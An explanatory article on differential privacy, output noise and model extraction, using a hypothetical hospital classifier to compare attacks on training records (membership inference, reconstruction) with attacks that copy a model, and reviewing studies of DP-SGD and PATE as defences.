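# Differential privacy, output noise and model extraction: protecting training data and protecting the model

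## What can leak through a model's answers, and what does noise do about it?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that the output of a computation will look almost the same whether or not any one person's record went into it. Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model, or recovering its parameters, from its answers to queries. Statisticians add random noise to published figures to protect the people behind the data, and companies that sell access to a model can also add noise to its answers to make the model harder to copy.

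Both problems arise when a model sits behind a query interface. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual commercial form, machine learning as a service. The provider keeps the model on its own computers, customers typically pay per query, and the two exchange only inputs and outputs. For example, a cancer hospital might train a classifier on 10,000 records, one per patient. Each record holds the patient's age, test results and treatment, and a label for whether the patient returned to hospital within a month. Other clinics send in their own patients' details and get back "yes" or "no" with a confidence score, such as 0.83.

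The hospital has to protect both the 10,000 records and the function that turns a patient's details into a prediction, which cost money to develop and which the hospital sells. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) divides attacks on confidentiality the same way, into those aimed at training data and those aimed at the model as intellectual property. The taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025) 
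groups data reconstruction, membership inference, property inference (learning a fact about the training set as a whole, such as its share of smokers) and model extraction together as "privacy attacks". That category covers attacks with different victims, since leaking the records harms patients and leaking the function harms the hospital.

### Attacks on the records

Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. If a model was trained on a cancer hospital's patient records, an employer could use membership inference to learn that a job applicant has had cancer.

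*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed how an attacker can infer whether a record was in a model's training set using only queries. Models often give more confident answers on the examples they trained on than on new ones, most of all when they overfit, that is, when they fit quirks of the training set that do not hold elsewhere. The attacker first trains several "shadow models" on similar data to imitate the target. Knowing which records each shadow model trained on, the attacker labels its outputs "in" or "out" and trains a classifier to tell the two apart. The attacker then sends the record of interest to the target and passes the answer to the classifier. Against models trained on 10,000 retail records, the attack reached a median accuracy of 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's, compared with 50% for random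 guessing. On a Texas hospital discharge dataset, it exceeded 70%.

Those figures made membership inference the standard test of leakage, but later work criticized them because an average reveals little about whether an attacker can be sure about any particular person. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) proposed counting how many true members an attack finds while wrongly flagging at most one non-member in a thousand. Most earlier attacks did poorly by that measure. The paper's own attack, LiRA, tests whether the target model's score on a record looks more like the scores of models trained with that record or those of models trained without it. LiRA was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at such low error rates.

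There is also the question of how many suspects are members to begin with. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, judge attacks by a precision that takes this into account:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Here p is the share of candidates who are members, TPR the share of members the attack catches, and FPR the share of non-members it wrongly flags. Suppose one candidate in ten was a patient, and the attack catches 90% of the patients and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Its precision is then 50%, meaning half the people it flags were not patients. Jebreel and colleagues require 95% precision against a model that does not overfit badly and is accurate enough to deploy, with an amount of computation an attacker could plausibly manage. They find that under these conditions the published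 attacks are weak threats, and that defending against them with DP may reduce accuracy for little benefit.

This is persuasive as a correction to the 94% figure but less so as a reason to drop the guarantee. An insurer whose suspicion of cancer rises from 10% to 50% has learned something it can act on, even though 50% is well short of the 95% bar. A review of published attacks also doesn't cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

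Reconstruction goes further than membership inference because the attacker recovers the contents of the records. *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides, presents the classic result, which Dinur and Nissim proved in 2002 for a database with one secret bit per person. The attacker asks how many people have a 1 in every possible subset, and receives each count with an error of at most E. The attacker then checks every possible database, discards any whose counts differ from an answer by more than E, and outputs one of those that remain. The output differs from the true database in at most 4E places. The people who have a 1 in the output but a 0 in the true database form a subset whose true count is zero and whose count in the output is the size of the subset. Both counts are within E of the same answer, so the subset has at most 2E people. The same limit applies to people who have a 0 in the output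 but a 1 in the true database. With 10,000 patients and errors of up to 100, the attacker gets at least 9,600 bits right.

The theorem shows that adding a little noise to each answer can fail to protect the data if there are enough answers, although no one could ask 2^10,000 questions in practice.

### Attacks on the function

An extraction attacker queries a model to copy it. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two motives. A thief wants to use the model without paying for it, while an attacker doing reconnaissance wants a private copy on which to prepare another attack, such as searching for inputs that fool the original or running membership inference with full access to the parameters. The motive determines what counts as a good copy.

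For theft, the attacker needs only task accuracy, meaning that the copy correctly predicts whether patients return. For reconnaissance, the attacker needs fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer is correct. The two measures can differ considerably. If the hospital's classifier and the copy each classify 90% of patients correctly but err on different patients, they agree on only 80%. Perfect fidelity on every possible input is called functional equivalence.

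For many neural networks, an attacker cannot recover the exact parameters from answers alone. Jagielski and colleagues note that multiplying the weights going into a neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights coming out by the same number leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The attacker can at best find one of many networks that give identical answers. Even that can take an impractical number of queries in the worst case. The researchers construct networks only 3k neurons wide that take on the order of p^k queries to extract, where p is the number of values an input can take. For 8-bit inputs and a width of 12 (k = 4), that is more than four billion queries. These networks are contrived for the proof, with behaviour that appears only in a tiny part of the input space, but the same team recovered the weights of ordinary two-layer networks from high-precision outputs.

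The parameters of simpler models are easy to extract. If the hospital uses logistic regression on 50 features, the model has 51 unknown numbers, and each confidence score, once converted to log-odds, gives one linear equation in those numbers, so 51 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for them. Oliynyk and colleagues report one to four queries per parameter for attacks of this type on logistic regression and small neural networks, and at least 11 per parameter for an older attack on linear classifiers that uses only labels. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) mentions attacks that recover only hyperparameters, such as the training method or whether the network has convolutional layers, which are common in image models.

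"Training data extraction", often shortened to "data extraction", is an attack on records, though it is regularly confused with model extraction. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) uses the term for attacks that recover training samples by interacting with a model, a stronger relative of membership inference. Recovering a patient's test results from the hospital's classifier is training data extraction, while obtaining a working rival classifier is model extraction and may reveal nothing about any patient.

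### The definition of differential privacy

DP concerns the records. Write A for a randomised procedure, which might publish a statistic, answer a query or train a whole model. Call two datasets D and D′ neighbours if one is the other with a single record added or removed. In the form that Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, give, A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs

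P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Since D and D′ can swap places, the bound holds in both directions. With ε = 1, the factor e^ε is about 2.7, so an embarrassing output that had a 1% chance of appearing without Anna's record has at most about a 2.7% plus δ chance of appearing with it. At ε = 0, the output would not depend on the data at all, so it would be useless.

The allowance δ covers rare failures, and it has to be small because a procedure could satisfy the definition and still expose each patient with probability δ. With the hospital's 10,000 patients, such a procedure would expose one patient on average if δ were 1/10,000, and 0.01 patients on average if δ were one in a million. This is why the usual advice is to keep δ far below one over the number of records.

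The definition puts a ceiling on membership inference directly. *An information theorist’s tour of differential privacy* (2025) treats the attacker as someone testing a hypothesis, with a false-alarm rate P_FA and a missed-detection rate P_MD, and states DP as

e^ε · P_FA + P_MD ≥ 1 − δ

Rearranged, this means the share of members an attack catches is at most e^ε times its false-alarm rate, plus δ. If ε = 1 and δ is negligible, an attack with a 1% false-alarm rate catches at most about 2.7% of members. When one candidate in ten is a member, the precision formula then gives a maximum precision of about 23%. These limits hold for any attack, whatever the attacker already knows about the other 9,999 patients.

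Large values of ε give a much weaker guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues report that analysts usually choose ε below one for simple database statistics, while deep learning practitioners have relaxed this to ten or less. At ε = 10, the factor e^ε is about 22,000, so the inequality alone would not rule out an attack that finds every member and wrongly flags only one in ten thousand non-members. Models with ε this large often resist known attacks anyway, but then the evidence for their safety comes from testing.

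The strength of the guarantee behind any quoted ε depends on two choices. One is the meaning of "neighbour". If a neighbour is made by replacing a record instead of adding or removing one, the same ε gives roughly twice the protection. The other is what counts as a record. Ponomareva and colleagues give an example in which each user contributes up to 20 training examples, so a guarantee of ε = 2 for one example weakens to ε = 40 for the user. The hospital avoids this because it holds one record per patient rather than one per visit. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau already use DP, as NIST notes, but the lack of standards makes vendors' promises difficult to compare. NIST issued *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help buyers judge them.

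### How much noise

The amount of noise depends on sensitivity, the most that a computed quantity can change when one record changes. If the hospital publishes how many of its patients returned within a month, one patient can change that count by at most 1. A sum of medical bills has no such limit, because the next bill could be any size. The usual remedy is clipping, which caps each bill before adding it to the total. With a cap of $50,000, for example, the sensitivity of the total is $50,000, but the total will be too low if any bills exceed the cap.

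The Laplace mechanism adds noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially, with a scale equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. For the count of returning patients at ε = 0.5, the scale is 2. A true count of 1,240 might be reported as 1,243.7, and the error will exceed 6 only about one time in twenty. The privacy guarantee holds because moving the centre of the curve by 1 changes its height at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/2), which is e^ε. The amount of noise does not depend on the size of the database, so an error that is negligible in a count of 1,240 would make a count of 3 useless.

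The Gaussian mechanism uses bell-curve noise instead, and needs a positive δ. Its classical form, for ε below one, sets the standard deviation at

σ = S₂ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

where S₂ is the sensitivity measured as ordinary straight-line distance. For the single count, with ε = 0.5 and δ of one in a million, σ is about 10.6, considerably worse than Laplace noise, whose standard deviation is 2.8. The advantage appears when the hospital releases many numbers together. Suppose it publishes 100 counts and one patient could affect all of them. Laplace noise must cover the sum of the changes, which is 100, and so has a standard deviation of about 283 on each count. Gaussian noise need only cover the distance, √100 = 10, and σ is about 106. Training a neural network involves vectors with millions of entries, which explains why Gaussian noise is the normal choice there.

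Randomised response, which Warner introduced in 1965 for surveys on awkward subjects, adds noise to yes-or-no answers. Each respondent gives the true answer with a fixed probability above one half and the false answer otherwise. To satisfy ε-DP, the probability of a false answer must be at least 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% at ε = 1. At that minimum, a "yes" is 2.7 times as likely from someone whose true answer is "yes" as from someone whose true answer is "no", so any respondent can plausibly deny it. Anyone who knows the probability of a false answer can still estimate the true proportion for a large group. If 30% would truthfully answer "yes", about 41% will say "yes", and the 30% can be calculated from that figure.

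This is harder to apply to the hospital's classifier than to a count. The confidence score lies between 0 and 1, and for a complicated model nobody may be able to prove that removing one patient changes the score by less than the full range. If the sensitivity is taken as 1, the Laplace mechanism at ε = 0.5 would add noise of scale 2 to a score that never exceeds 1. A useful private answer therefore requires making the prediction provably stable before adding noise.

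### Many answers, and what an attacker does with them

Under the basic rule of composition, the total ε for a series of DP answers is the sum of their individual ε values, and the same is true of δ. A hundred answers at ε = 0.1 therefore have a total ε of 10. More refined rules give a smaller total ε in return for a slightly larger δ, but the total still grows with every answer. If each answer draws on a separate group of patients, such as those in one ward, each record enters only one computation, so the total ε is the largest single ε.

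Repeating a question shows why the ε values have to be summed. If someone asks the same yes-or-no question 25 times, with fresh randomised response at ε = 1 each time, the majority answer is wrong less than 1% of the time. Each reply is deniable on its own, but together they have a nominal ε of 25, which guarantees practically nothing. A privacy budget therefore limits the total ε of all released answers. An extraction attacker also has a query budget, which is the number of queries that money, rate limits or patience allow. The two budgets are separate, and the size of one doesn't determine the size of the other.

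Any computation on a DP output that does not use the data again is called post-processing, and it cannot weaken the guarantee, even if an attacker has unlimited computing power. The hospital can round 1,243.7 to 1,244, and the figure still satisfies DP with ε = 0.5. Similarly, if someone trains a machine learning model on DP answers, the patients keep the same protection that those answers gave them.

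Because protection carries forward in this way, engineers can choose where to add the noise. They can add it to the data, to the training process so that the finished model satisfies DP (private training), or to each prediction while keeping the model hidden (private prediction). They can also add it to the trained parameters, which DP papers often call "output perturbation" because the parameters are the output of the training algorithm. Ponomareva and colleagues describe early work that did this for logistic regression, where the mathematics is simple enough to bound how far one record can move the weights. In work on model extraction, "output perturbation" means changing an answer before returning it, either with random noise or by a designed change such as rounding the confidence score. Oliynyk and colleagues count this second kind among the most prominent defences against copying.

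Both literatures use the same terms, and sometimes the same Laplace noise, but they size the noise for different purposes. Suppose the hospital trains its classifier a second time without Anna's record. DP requires that an outsider can't easily tell which of the two versions is answering. An extraction attacker doesn't need to tell them apart, because a copy of either would do. Shokri and colleagues make a related point: if a model has found a real link between a test result and a patient's prospects, that link also holds for people who were never in the data, and no useful model can conceal it. To frustrate copying, noise would have to make the hospital's classifier hard to distinguish from others that give different predictions for a great many patients. Anyone who proposes to add noise to a model's answers therefore has to decide whether it is meant to hide the effect of one record or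 the differences between that model and others.

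## Does training with differential privacy stop a model from being copied?

Training with DP doesn't guarantee protection against copying because, as NIST notes, DP protects the training data and not the model. Experiments have found that private training can make a particular copying attack work either better or worse.

### What the noise in training hides

The usual method of private training is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training takes a batch of patients and calculates a gradient for each one, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to adjust the model's weights to reduce the error on that patient. It then moves the weights a small step along the average gradient, and repeats this many times. DP-SGD adds two operations to each step. It shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, so that one patient can change the sum of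 the gradients by at most C, and it adds Gaussian noise, scaled to C, to that sum. An accounting method combines the privacy losses of all the steps into a single ε and δ for the finished model.

In *ML-DOCTOR*, a study of several attacks on image classifiers, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) calculate how much noise DP training needs. For 1,000 steps with C = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, each step needs noise with a standard deviation of 155. Suppose the cancer hospital uses all 10,000 patients in every step. Anna's gradient has a length of at most 1, so the noise hides it. But if a certain test result really does predict that patients will return, and this gives their gradients an average pull of 0.1 in one direction, the pulls add up to 1,000, more than six times the noise. The model then learns the link between the test result and returning to hospital while Anna's own contribution stays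 hidden, which is what DP is designed to do.

DP-SGD adds noise only during training. Afterwards the weights are fixed, and the model gives the same answer each time it receives the same input. Every answer is post-processing of a model that already satisfies DP, so the hospital can answer a million queries without using any more of its privacy budget. The hospital therefore doesn't need to limit queries to preserve the DP guarantee, even when they come from an attacker trying to extract the model.

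### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression shows most clearly how little private training does to stop a copy. The model multiplies each of d features by a weight, adds up the results together with an intercept β, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Here x is the list of the patient's features and w is the list of weights. Taking the log-odds of the probability undoes the conversion:

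ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

The attacker chose x and received p, so d + 1 answers are enough to solve for the d weights and β, as 51 were for a model with 50 features. The queries must produce linearly independent equations, meaning that none follows from the others.

Suppose a version of the hospital's model has two features, a scaled age and a test result. Ordinary training would have produced weights of 1.20 and −0.70 and an intercept of 0.30, but the noise in DP-SGD moved these to 1.05, −0.82 and 0.41. The attacker first sets both features to zero and receives 0.6011, whose log-odds are the intercept, 0.41. Setting only the age to 1 returns 0.8115, or log-odds of 1.46, and subtracting the intercept gives a weight of 1.05. Setting only the test result to 1 returns 0.3989, or log-odds of −0.41, which gives a weight of −0.82. After three queries, the attacker has the complete private model.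 The attacker has not learned the values 1.20, −0.70 and 0.30, but has no use for them, because the hospital never deployed the model they belong to.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, ran this attack on logistic regressions they had trained on public datasets. It took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the original on every input tested, and the probabilities differed by less than one billionth. At Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per 1,000 queries, a copy cost less than ten cents. For a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters, the researchers could not solve the equations exactly, so they fitted the parameters numerically. With 11,125 queries, their copy matched the network on 99.96% of test inputs.

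None of these models was trained with differential privacy, but the attack on logistic regression would work the same way if they had been. Its equations contain only the weights of the deployed model, so it doesn't matter how the owner trained them. The number of training records doesn't matter either. If the hospital pooled its data with others and trained on a million patients, its private model would improve, because the same noise has less effect when there are more records. An attacker would still need only 51 queries to copy a model with 50 features.

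The hospital could force an attacker to use more queries by returning only "yes" or "no". Against linear models that returned only labels, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 2,050 queries on average with an older attack that locates the boundary between the two answers. An attack that repeatedly retrained a copy, choosing new queries where the copy was least certain, needed 827 to match the original on more than 99% of inputs. That is still more than 41, but the increase comes from giving less information in each answer, which the hospital can do with or without DP.

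Tramèr and colleagues also give a limiting case, a training algorithm that throws the data away and sets every weight to zero. Its output does not depend on anyone's record, so it satisfies DP with ε = 0, the strongest possible guarantee. An attacker can still recover all the model's weights with d + 1 queries.

A model with ε = 0 can be worth stealing, even though one that answers 0.5 for every patient is not. For example, an experienced oncologist could write a scoring formula from general medical knowledge, without looking at the hospital's records. The formula would have ε = 0 with respect to those records, it could be worth a lot of money, and 51 queries would copy it. DP compares the models that a training procedure would produce from two different datasets. The attacker queries the one model that the procedure did produce, and the definition sets no minimum on the number of queries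 needed to identify that model.

### Stretching the guarantee to the whole dataset

DP can hide one record, and group privacy extends that guarantee to datasets that differ in k records. Group privacy is therefore the relevant rule for determining whether a strong enough version of DP would hide all the records, and with them the function that the model learned.

The rule follows from applying the definition k times. It is simplest to take the form of DP in which a neighbouring dataset has one record replaced, and to ignore δ for the moment. Start with the hospital's dataset and swap one patient for a stranger. The probability of any given outcome changes by at most a factor of e^ε. Swapping a second patient changes it by at most another factor of e^ε, and after k swaps the limit is e^(kε). (If neighbours differ by adding or removing a record, the exponent doubles.)

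| Patients replaced | Largest change in probability at ε = 1 | Largest change at ε = 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 2.7 | factor of 1.0001 |
| 10 | factor of 22,000 | factor of 1.001 |
| 100 | factor of 2.7 × 10^43 | factor of 1.01 |
| 10,000 | factor of about 10^4,343 | factor of 2.7 |

For two completely different sets of 10,000 patients, the bound at ε = 1 allows an outcome to be up to e^10,000 times more likely with one set than with the other. That number has more than 4,000 digits, so the bound rules out nothing that anyone could observe. Training can still produce one model almost every time from the hospital's dataset and another model almost every time from a different dataset.

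The allowance δ also grows with each swap, which weakens the guarantee further. After k swaps it has become δ(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε)). With ε = 1 and δ of one in a million, this passes 1 at the fifteenth patient. Since no probability exceeds 1, the inequality then holds for every procedure, private or not. Many practical uses of DP have an ε larger than 1. NIST gives an ε of 19.61 for the 2020 US Census release.

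To get a meaningful bound across all 10,000 records, the hospital would need an ε near 1/10,000. The probability of any outcome could then differ by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, between any two datasets. Suppose someone reverses every label in the training data, so that each patient who returned to hospital appears as one who did not. A training method that works should produce a classifier that is right more than half the time from the true data, and one that is wrong more than half the time from the reversed data. Let q be the probability that it succeeds in each case. On the reversed data, it then produces a classifier that is right more than half the time with probability at most 1 − q. The bound requires q ≤ e(1 − q), so q can be at most about 73%.

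That 73% is also the probability that a person gives the true answer under randomised response at ε = 1. Together, the hospital's 10,000 records would influence the model no more than one respondent's true answer influences their noisy reply. In more than a quarter of training runs, the hospital would get a classifier no better than a coin toss. Even then, the attacker could copy the model with 51 queries, but would have little reason to do so.

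Group privacy also helps to explain the negative results that NIST reports from several papers on using DP against a different attack, property inference. If the share of smokers among the hospital's patients rises from 20% to 30%, then 1,000 records have changed, and at ε = 1 the bound is e^1,000. Like the share of smokers, the function that the hospital sells reflects patterns across thousands of patients, and removing any one patient hardly alters it.

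### What happened when researchers tried it

DP-SGD might hinder copying as a side effect, even if it doesn't guarantee protection, but it might also make copying easier. Clipping and noise change where the model draws the boundaries between classes. If they leave those boundaries irregular, a copy trained on a limited number of the model's answers will reproduce them less well. On the other hand, private training reduces overfitting, and overfitted models seem to be harder to copy. An overfitted model has quirks around the examples it memorised, which an attacker can't easily reproduce without those examples.

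Liu and colleagues found support for this second effect in models trained without DP. They trained 20 image classifiers, using five network designs on four datasets, and attacked each one. Membership inference and model extraction tended to succeed on different models, with a correlation of −0.82. Some of that probably reflects differences between the datasets. But when they trained models for longer on the same data, from 10 to 100 passes, membership inference became more accurate and the copies became less faithful.

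The researchers then applied DP-SGD to the smallest of their networks, with ε between about 5 and 10 and δ of 1/100,000. They divided each dataset into four equal parts and trained the target model on one of them. The attacker sent another part to the target as queries, received the full list of class probabilities for each image, and trained a network of the same design to reproduce them. The researchers scored the copy by agreement, which is fidelity measured on test images. The table gives the results for one of the two noise settings they tried on each dataset. Each query count is a quarter of the dataset's size.

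| Dataset | Queries | ε | Target's accuracy, ordinary → private | Copy's agreement, ordinary → private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (facial attributes) | about 50,600 | 5.1 | 70.6% → 65.4% | 80.3% → 90.3% |
| FMNIST (clothing) | 17,500 | 8.4 | 90.3% → 83.0% | 93.2% → 92.8% |
| UTKFace (race, from face photographs) | about 5,500 | 9.6 | 81.8% → 69.8% | 90.7% → 84.5% |
| STL10 (animals and vehicles) | 3,250 | 8.8 | 51.6% → 34.7% | 66.3% → 50.1% |

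DP-SGD worked as designed against membership inference, reducing the attack's accuracy to between 50% and 54% on all four datasets, where 50% is guessing. Its effect on copying was inconsistent. Agreement between the copy and the original model fell by 16 percentage points on STL10 and by 6 on UTKFace, barely changed on FMNIST, and rose by 10 on CelebA.

Scarce data may explain why private training made some models harder to copy. Copies became less faithful where the data were scarcest and the private model had lost the most accuracy. On STL10, the target had only 3,250 training images. With so few images to outweigh the noise, it lost a third of its accuracy, and the attacker had only 3,250 queries to learn the resulting erratic function. On CelebA, where both had about 50,600 images, the private model lost 5 points of accuracy and became easier to copy. Four datasets aren't enough to tell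 whether the cause was the target's shortage of data, the attacker's shortage, or the difficulty of the images.

Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who queried the target with 70% of its own training images. This attacker did worse against ordinary models than the one who used fresh images. On CelebA, for example, agreement was 75% compared with 80%. The researchers suggest that a model is so confident about images it has memorised that its probabilities carry little information. Both attackers reached 90% against the private CelebA model, which fits the idea that DP-SGD removed the memorisation that had hindered copying.

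Where agreement did fall, the result covers only one attack at one query budget. The researchers trained their copies on the target's answers, and Jagielski and colleagues argue that attacks of this type are poorly suited to reaching very high fidelity in any case. On STL10, this attacker reached 50% agreement with 3,250 queries, but someone with more queries or a better method might get further.

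### Harder to copy, or just worse?

In a more recent experiment, Trieu, Javadi and Basilakis (2026) tried many levels of noise. Their paper, *A Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Framework for Edge Intelligence*, is about models that run on servers close to the sensors they serve. In their scenario, an attacker takes over one of the connected devices and uses it to send queries, receiving only the predicted label. The model was trained on 3,601 sensor recordings to detect a fault symptom in part of a car, and another 1,320 were used for testing. The attacker queried it with 15% or 30% of the test recordings plus an equal number of slightly altered ones, for a total of about 400 or 800 queries.

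The researchers varied the noise multiplier from 0.1 to 2.0. This multiplier is the standard deviation of the noise in each step divided by the clipping limit. At 0.1, ε was in the tens of thousands or higher, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee. At 0.5 it was below 10, and at 1.0 it was in the low single digits. They measured the gap between the target's and the copy's accuracy on the remaining test recordings, and took a larger gap to mean that the model was harder to extract.

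Trieu and colleagues conclude that private training makes an attacker's queries less productive, but their figures for the larger query budget are hard to reconcile with that. The gap fell from 9.7 percentage points at the lowest noise level to 5.2 at a noise multiplier of 0.5 and 2.4 at 2.0, so by their measure extraction became easier as privacy became stronger. With the smaller budget, the gap also fell, from roughly 15 points to 10 and then 5.

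The gap narrowed because the target got worse. Its accuracy fell 12 points, from about 72% to about 60%, on a two-class task where guessing gets about half right. With the larger budget, the copy's accuracy fell only about 4 points, from about 62% to somewhere near 58%.

Fidelity also can't be determined from these figures. When there are two classes, and the target and the copy have accuracies a and b, their agreement can be anywhere between |a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|. It is lowest when their mistakes overlap as little as possible and highest when they overlap as much as possible. At the lowest noise level, accuracies of 72% and 62% allow any agreement from 34% to 90%. At the highest, accuracies of 60% and 58% allow 18% to 98%. The copies could therefore have become more or less faithful as the noise increased, with the same accuracies. Tramèr and colleagues had noted a related case ten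 years earlier, in which a copy predicts the true labels better than the original does but still matches the original poorly.

To assess the risk of theft, the hospital should measure the copy's task accuracy and preferably compare it with what a rival clinic could achieve by training on its own patients' data. For reconnaissance, it should measure fidelity instead, because inputs that fool a faithful copy are more likely to fool the original. A differentially private model that is wrong about many patients can still be copied perfectly, as the three-query example shows.

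Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues did measure fidelity in *On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, a study presented in July 2025. In their setting, customers also receive counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to an input that would reverse the prediction. For instance, the hospital might tell a clinic that the answer would have been "no" if one test result had been slightly lower. This is useful to a doctor, but it also gives an attacker a second point on the other side of the boundary for every query.

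The researchers trained one network to predict whether house prices were above the median and another to detect from brain recordings whether a person's eyes were open. A separate network generated explanations of the predictions. They added DP noise while training the predictor, the explainer, both or neither, and let an attacker make between 50 and 1,000 queries. On the housing data with no DP, the copy's agreement with the predictor rose from 70% at 50 queries to 80% at 1,000. With the strongest noise in the explainer alone, it rose from 50% to 72%. Noise in the predictor alone had a smaller effect, and agreement peaked at 76% with the lightest noise and 75% with the middle level. Light noise in the predictor combined with noise in the explainer limited agreement to about 70%.

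Fidelity did fall here, which is better evidence of resistance than a change in accuracy. But the noise also made the predictions less accurate and the explanations much less useful. With the strongest noise in the predictor, accuracy on the brain recordings fell from 94% to 85%, and the share of positive cases the model found fell from 90% to 66%. The effect on the explanations was even larger. On the housing data, an explanation from the ordinary explainer raised the model's probability for the desired class by 0.49 on average. With the strongest noise in the explainer, the rise was only 0.06, so most of these explanations could no longer have reversed a prediction. An owner might do as well to stop giving explanations, but the study didn't test this, because the attacker received explanations in every scenario.

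Ezzeddine and colleagues report the noise level for each setting but not the ε. Their lowest noise level was 0.1, for which Trieu and colleagues calculated an ε of at least tens of thousands on a different dataset. If the housing model was similar, it had almost no formal privacy, and the drop from 80% to 76% came from how clipping and noise changed the training.

To find out whether private training makes a model harder to copy, researchers would need to compare a private model with an ordinary one that is equally inaccurate. They could train the ordinary model on fewer records until its accuracy matched the private model's, then attack both with the same number of queries and measure how closely each copy agreed with its original. If the private model's copy was less faithful, DP-SGD would have contributed to the resistance. Equally faithful copies would mean that the hospital could have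 had the same resistance by selling a less accurate ordinary model. None of these three studies made that comparison. The CelebA result is the hardest to reconcile with a general protective effect, because the private model there was less accurate than the ordinary one, yet its copy was more faithful.

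## How does noise on each answer protect the training data, and how many answers can it cover?

A model trained with DP can answer any number of queries, but the noise in training makes it less accurate. *Privacy-preserving Prediction* (Dwork and Feldman, 2018) proposed an alternative called private prediction, in which the owner trains without noise, keeps the model hidden and makes the answers differentially private instead. The guarantee covers all the answers together. Each answer uses part of the privacy budget, and the owner has to stop answering when the budget runs out.

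In return, private prediction can need less data than publishing the model privately. Suppose the hospital learns a cutoff for one test result from its records and predicts that patients above it will return. To publish the cutoff under DP with δ = 0, it needs a number of patients that grows with the logarithm of the number of possible results, so a more finely recorded test requires more patients. *Private Everlasting Prediction* (2023), describing Dwork and Feldman's work, explains that the number needed to answer a single query privately does not grow this way.

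A private answer still needs a prediction that no single patient's data can change much, and the usual way to get one from a complicated model is to split up the training data.

### Splitting the data and counting votes

The hospital divides its 10,000 patients at random into 250 groups of 40 and trains a separate classifier on each group, using any method. When a clinic sends in a patient's details, all 250 classifiers predict "yes" or "no". The hospital counts these predictions as votes, adds separate random noise to each of the two counts, and returns the label with the higher noisy count. It keeps the counts secret.

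Anna's record is in only one group. Removing or replacing it might completely change the classifier trained on that group, but the other 249 stay the same. At worst, one vote switches from "yes" to "no", so one count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1. The two counts together therefore have a sensitivity of 2, whatever kind of model the hospital uses. Laplace noise with a scale of 20 gives each answer an ε of 2/20, or 0.1.

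Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) used these settings with 250 models in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. They put the ε of each answer at 0.05 in places, but their theorem gives 0.1. Noise on this scale would reverse a vote of 200 to 50 about once in 760 answers. Splitting the data can reduce accuracy more than the noise does. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each model had about 240 training images and averaged 84% accuracy, compared with 99% for one model trained on all the images. The noisy vote reached 93%. With only 40 patients per group, the hospital's classifiers might be much less accurate.

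### How many answers the budget covers

Basic composition puts 100 of these answers at a total ε of 10, but advanced composition gives a lower total. One answer may make it look slightly more likely that Anna's record was in the data and the next slightly less likely, so it is improbable that all 100 point the same way. In return for a small δ, the total for T answers at this noise level is

ε = 0.01·T + 0.1·√(2T·ln(1/δ))

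With δ of 1/100,000, 100 answers use 5.8 units of the privacy budget instead of 10, and a budget of 10 covers 246 answers. All the clinics share those 246, so if they send a total of ten queries a day, the hospital will have to stop answering in less than a month.

Both rules count the privacy loss from every answer as if the vote might be close, although a near-unanimous vote reveals much less. Suppose 240 classifiers vote "yes" with Anna's record in the data and 239 without it. The noise then produces a "no" about once in 29,000 answers with her record and once in 27,000 without it. A "no" would be slight evidence that her record is absent, because it is 1.1 times as likely without it, which is the ratio an ε of 0.1 allows. But a "no" almost never appears, and a "yes" is almost equally likely with or without her record. In a close vote, every answer gives some evidence. If Anna's record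 changes the vote from 125–125 to 126–124, the chance of a "yes" rises from 50% to 52.5%.

Papernot and colleagues therefore calculated the privacy loss of each answer from how one-sided its vote was. For 100 answers on MNIST, this reduced the total privacy loss from 5.80 to 2.04. But the total now depends on the private data, so publishing it could leak information too. An owner who wants to publish the total has to add noise to it first. Papernot and colleagues didn't add this noise to their reported figures. The hospital also can't promise its clinics a fixed number of answers, since the number depends on how many of their queries produce close votes.

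### Training a student on the noisy answers

The 250 models in this experiment are "teachers" in a method called PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles). They label a limited number of public examples instead of serving customers. A new model, the "student", trains on those noisy labels, and the owner releases the student and keeps the teachers hidden. Since the labels are the student's only source of information about the private data, everything it does afterwards is post-processing. Its total ε therefore stays at the amount used to produce the labels, even if someone obtains its weights.

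On MNIST, the student had 9,000 unlabelled images and received labels for 100 of them. It used the rest to learn what digits look like in general. It reached 98.0% accuracy at a total ε of 2.04. The best earlier result that the researchers cite, from DP-SGD, was 97% at an ε of 8.

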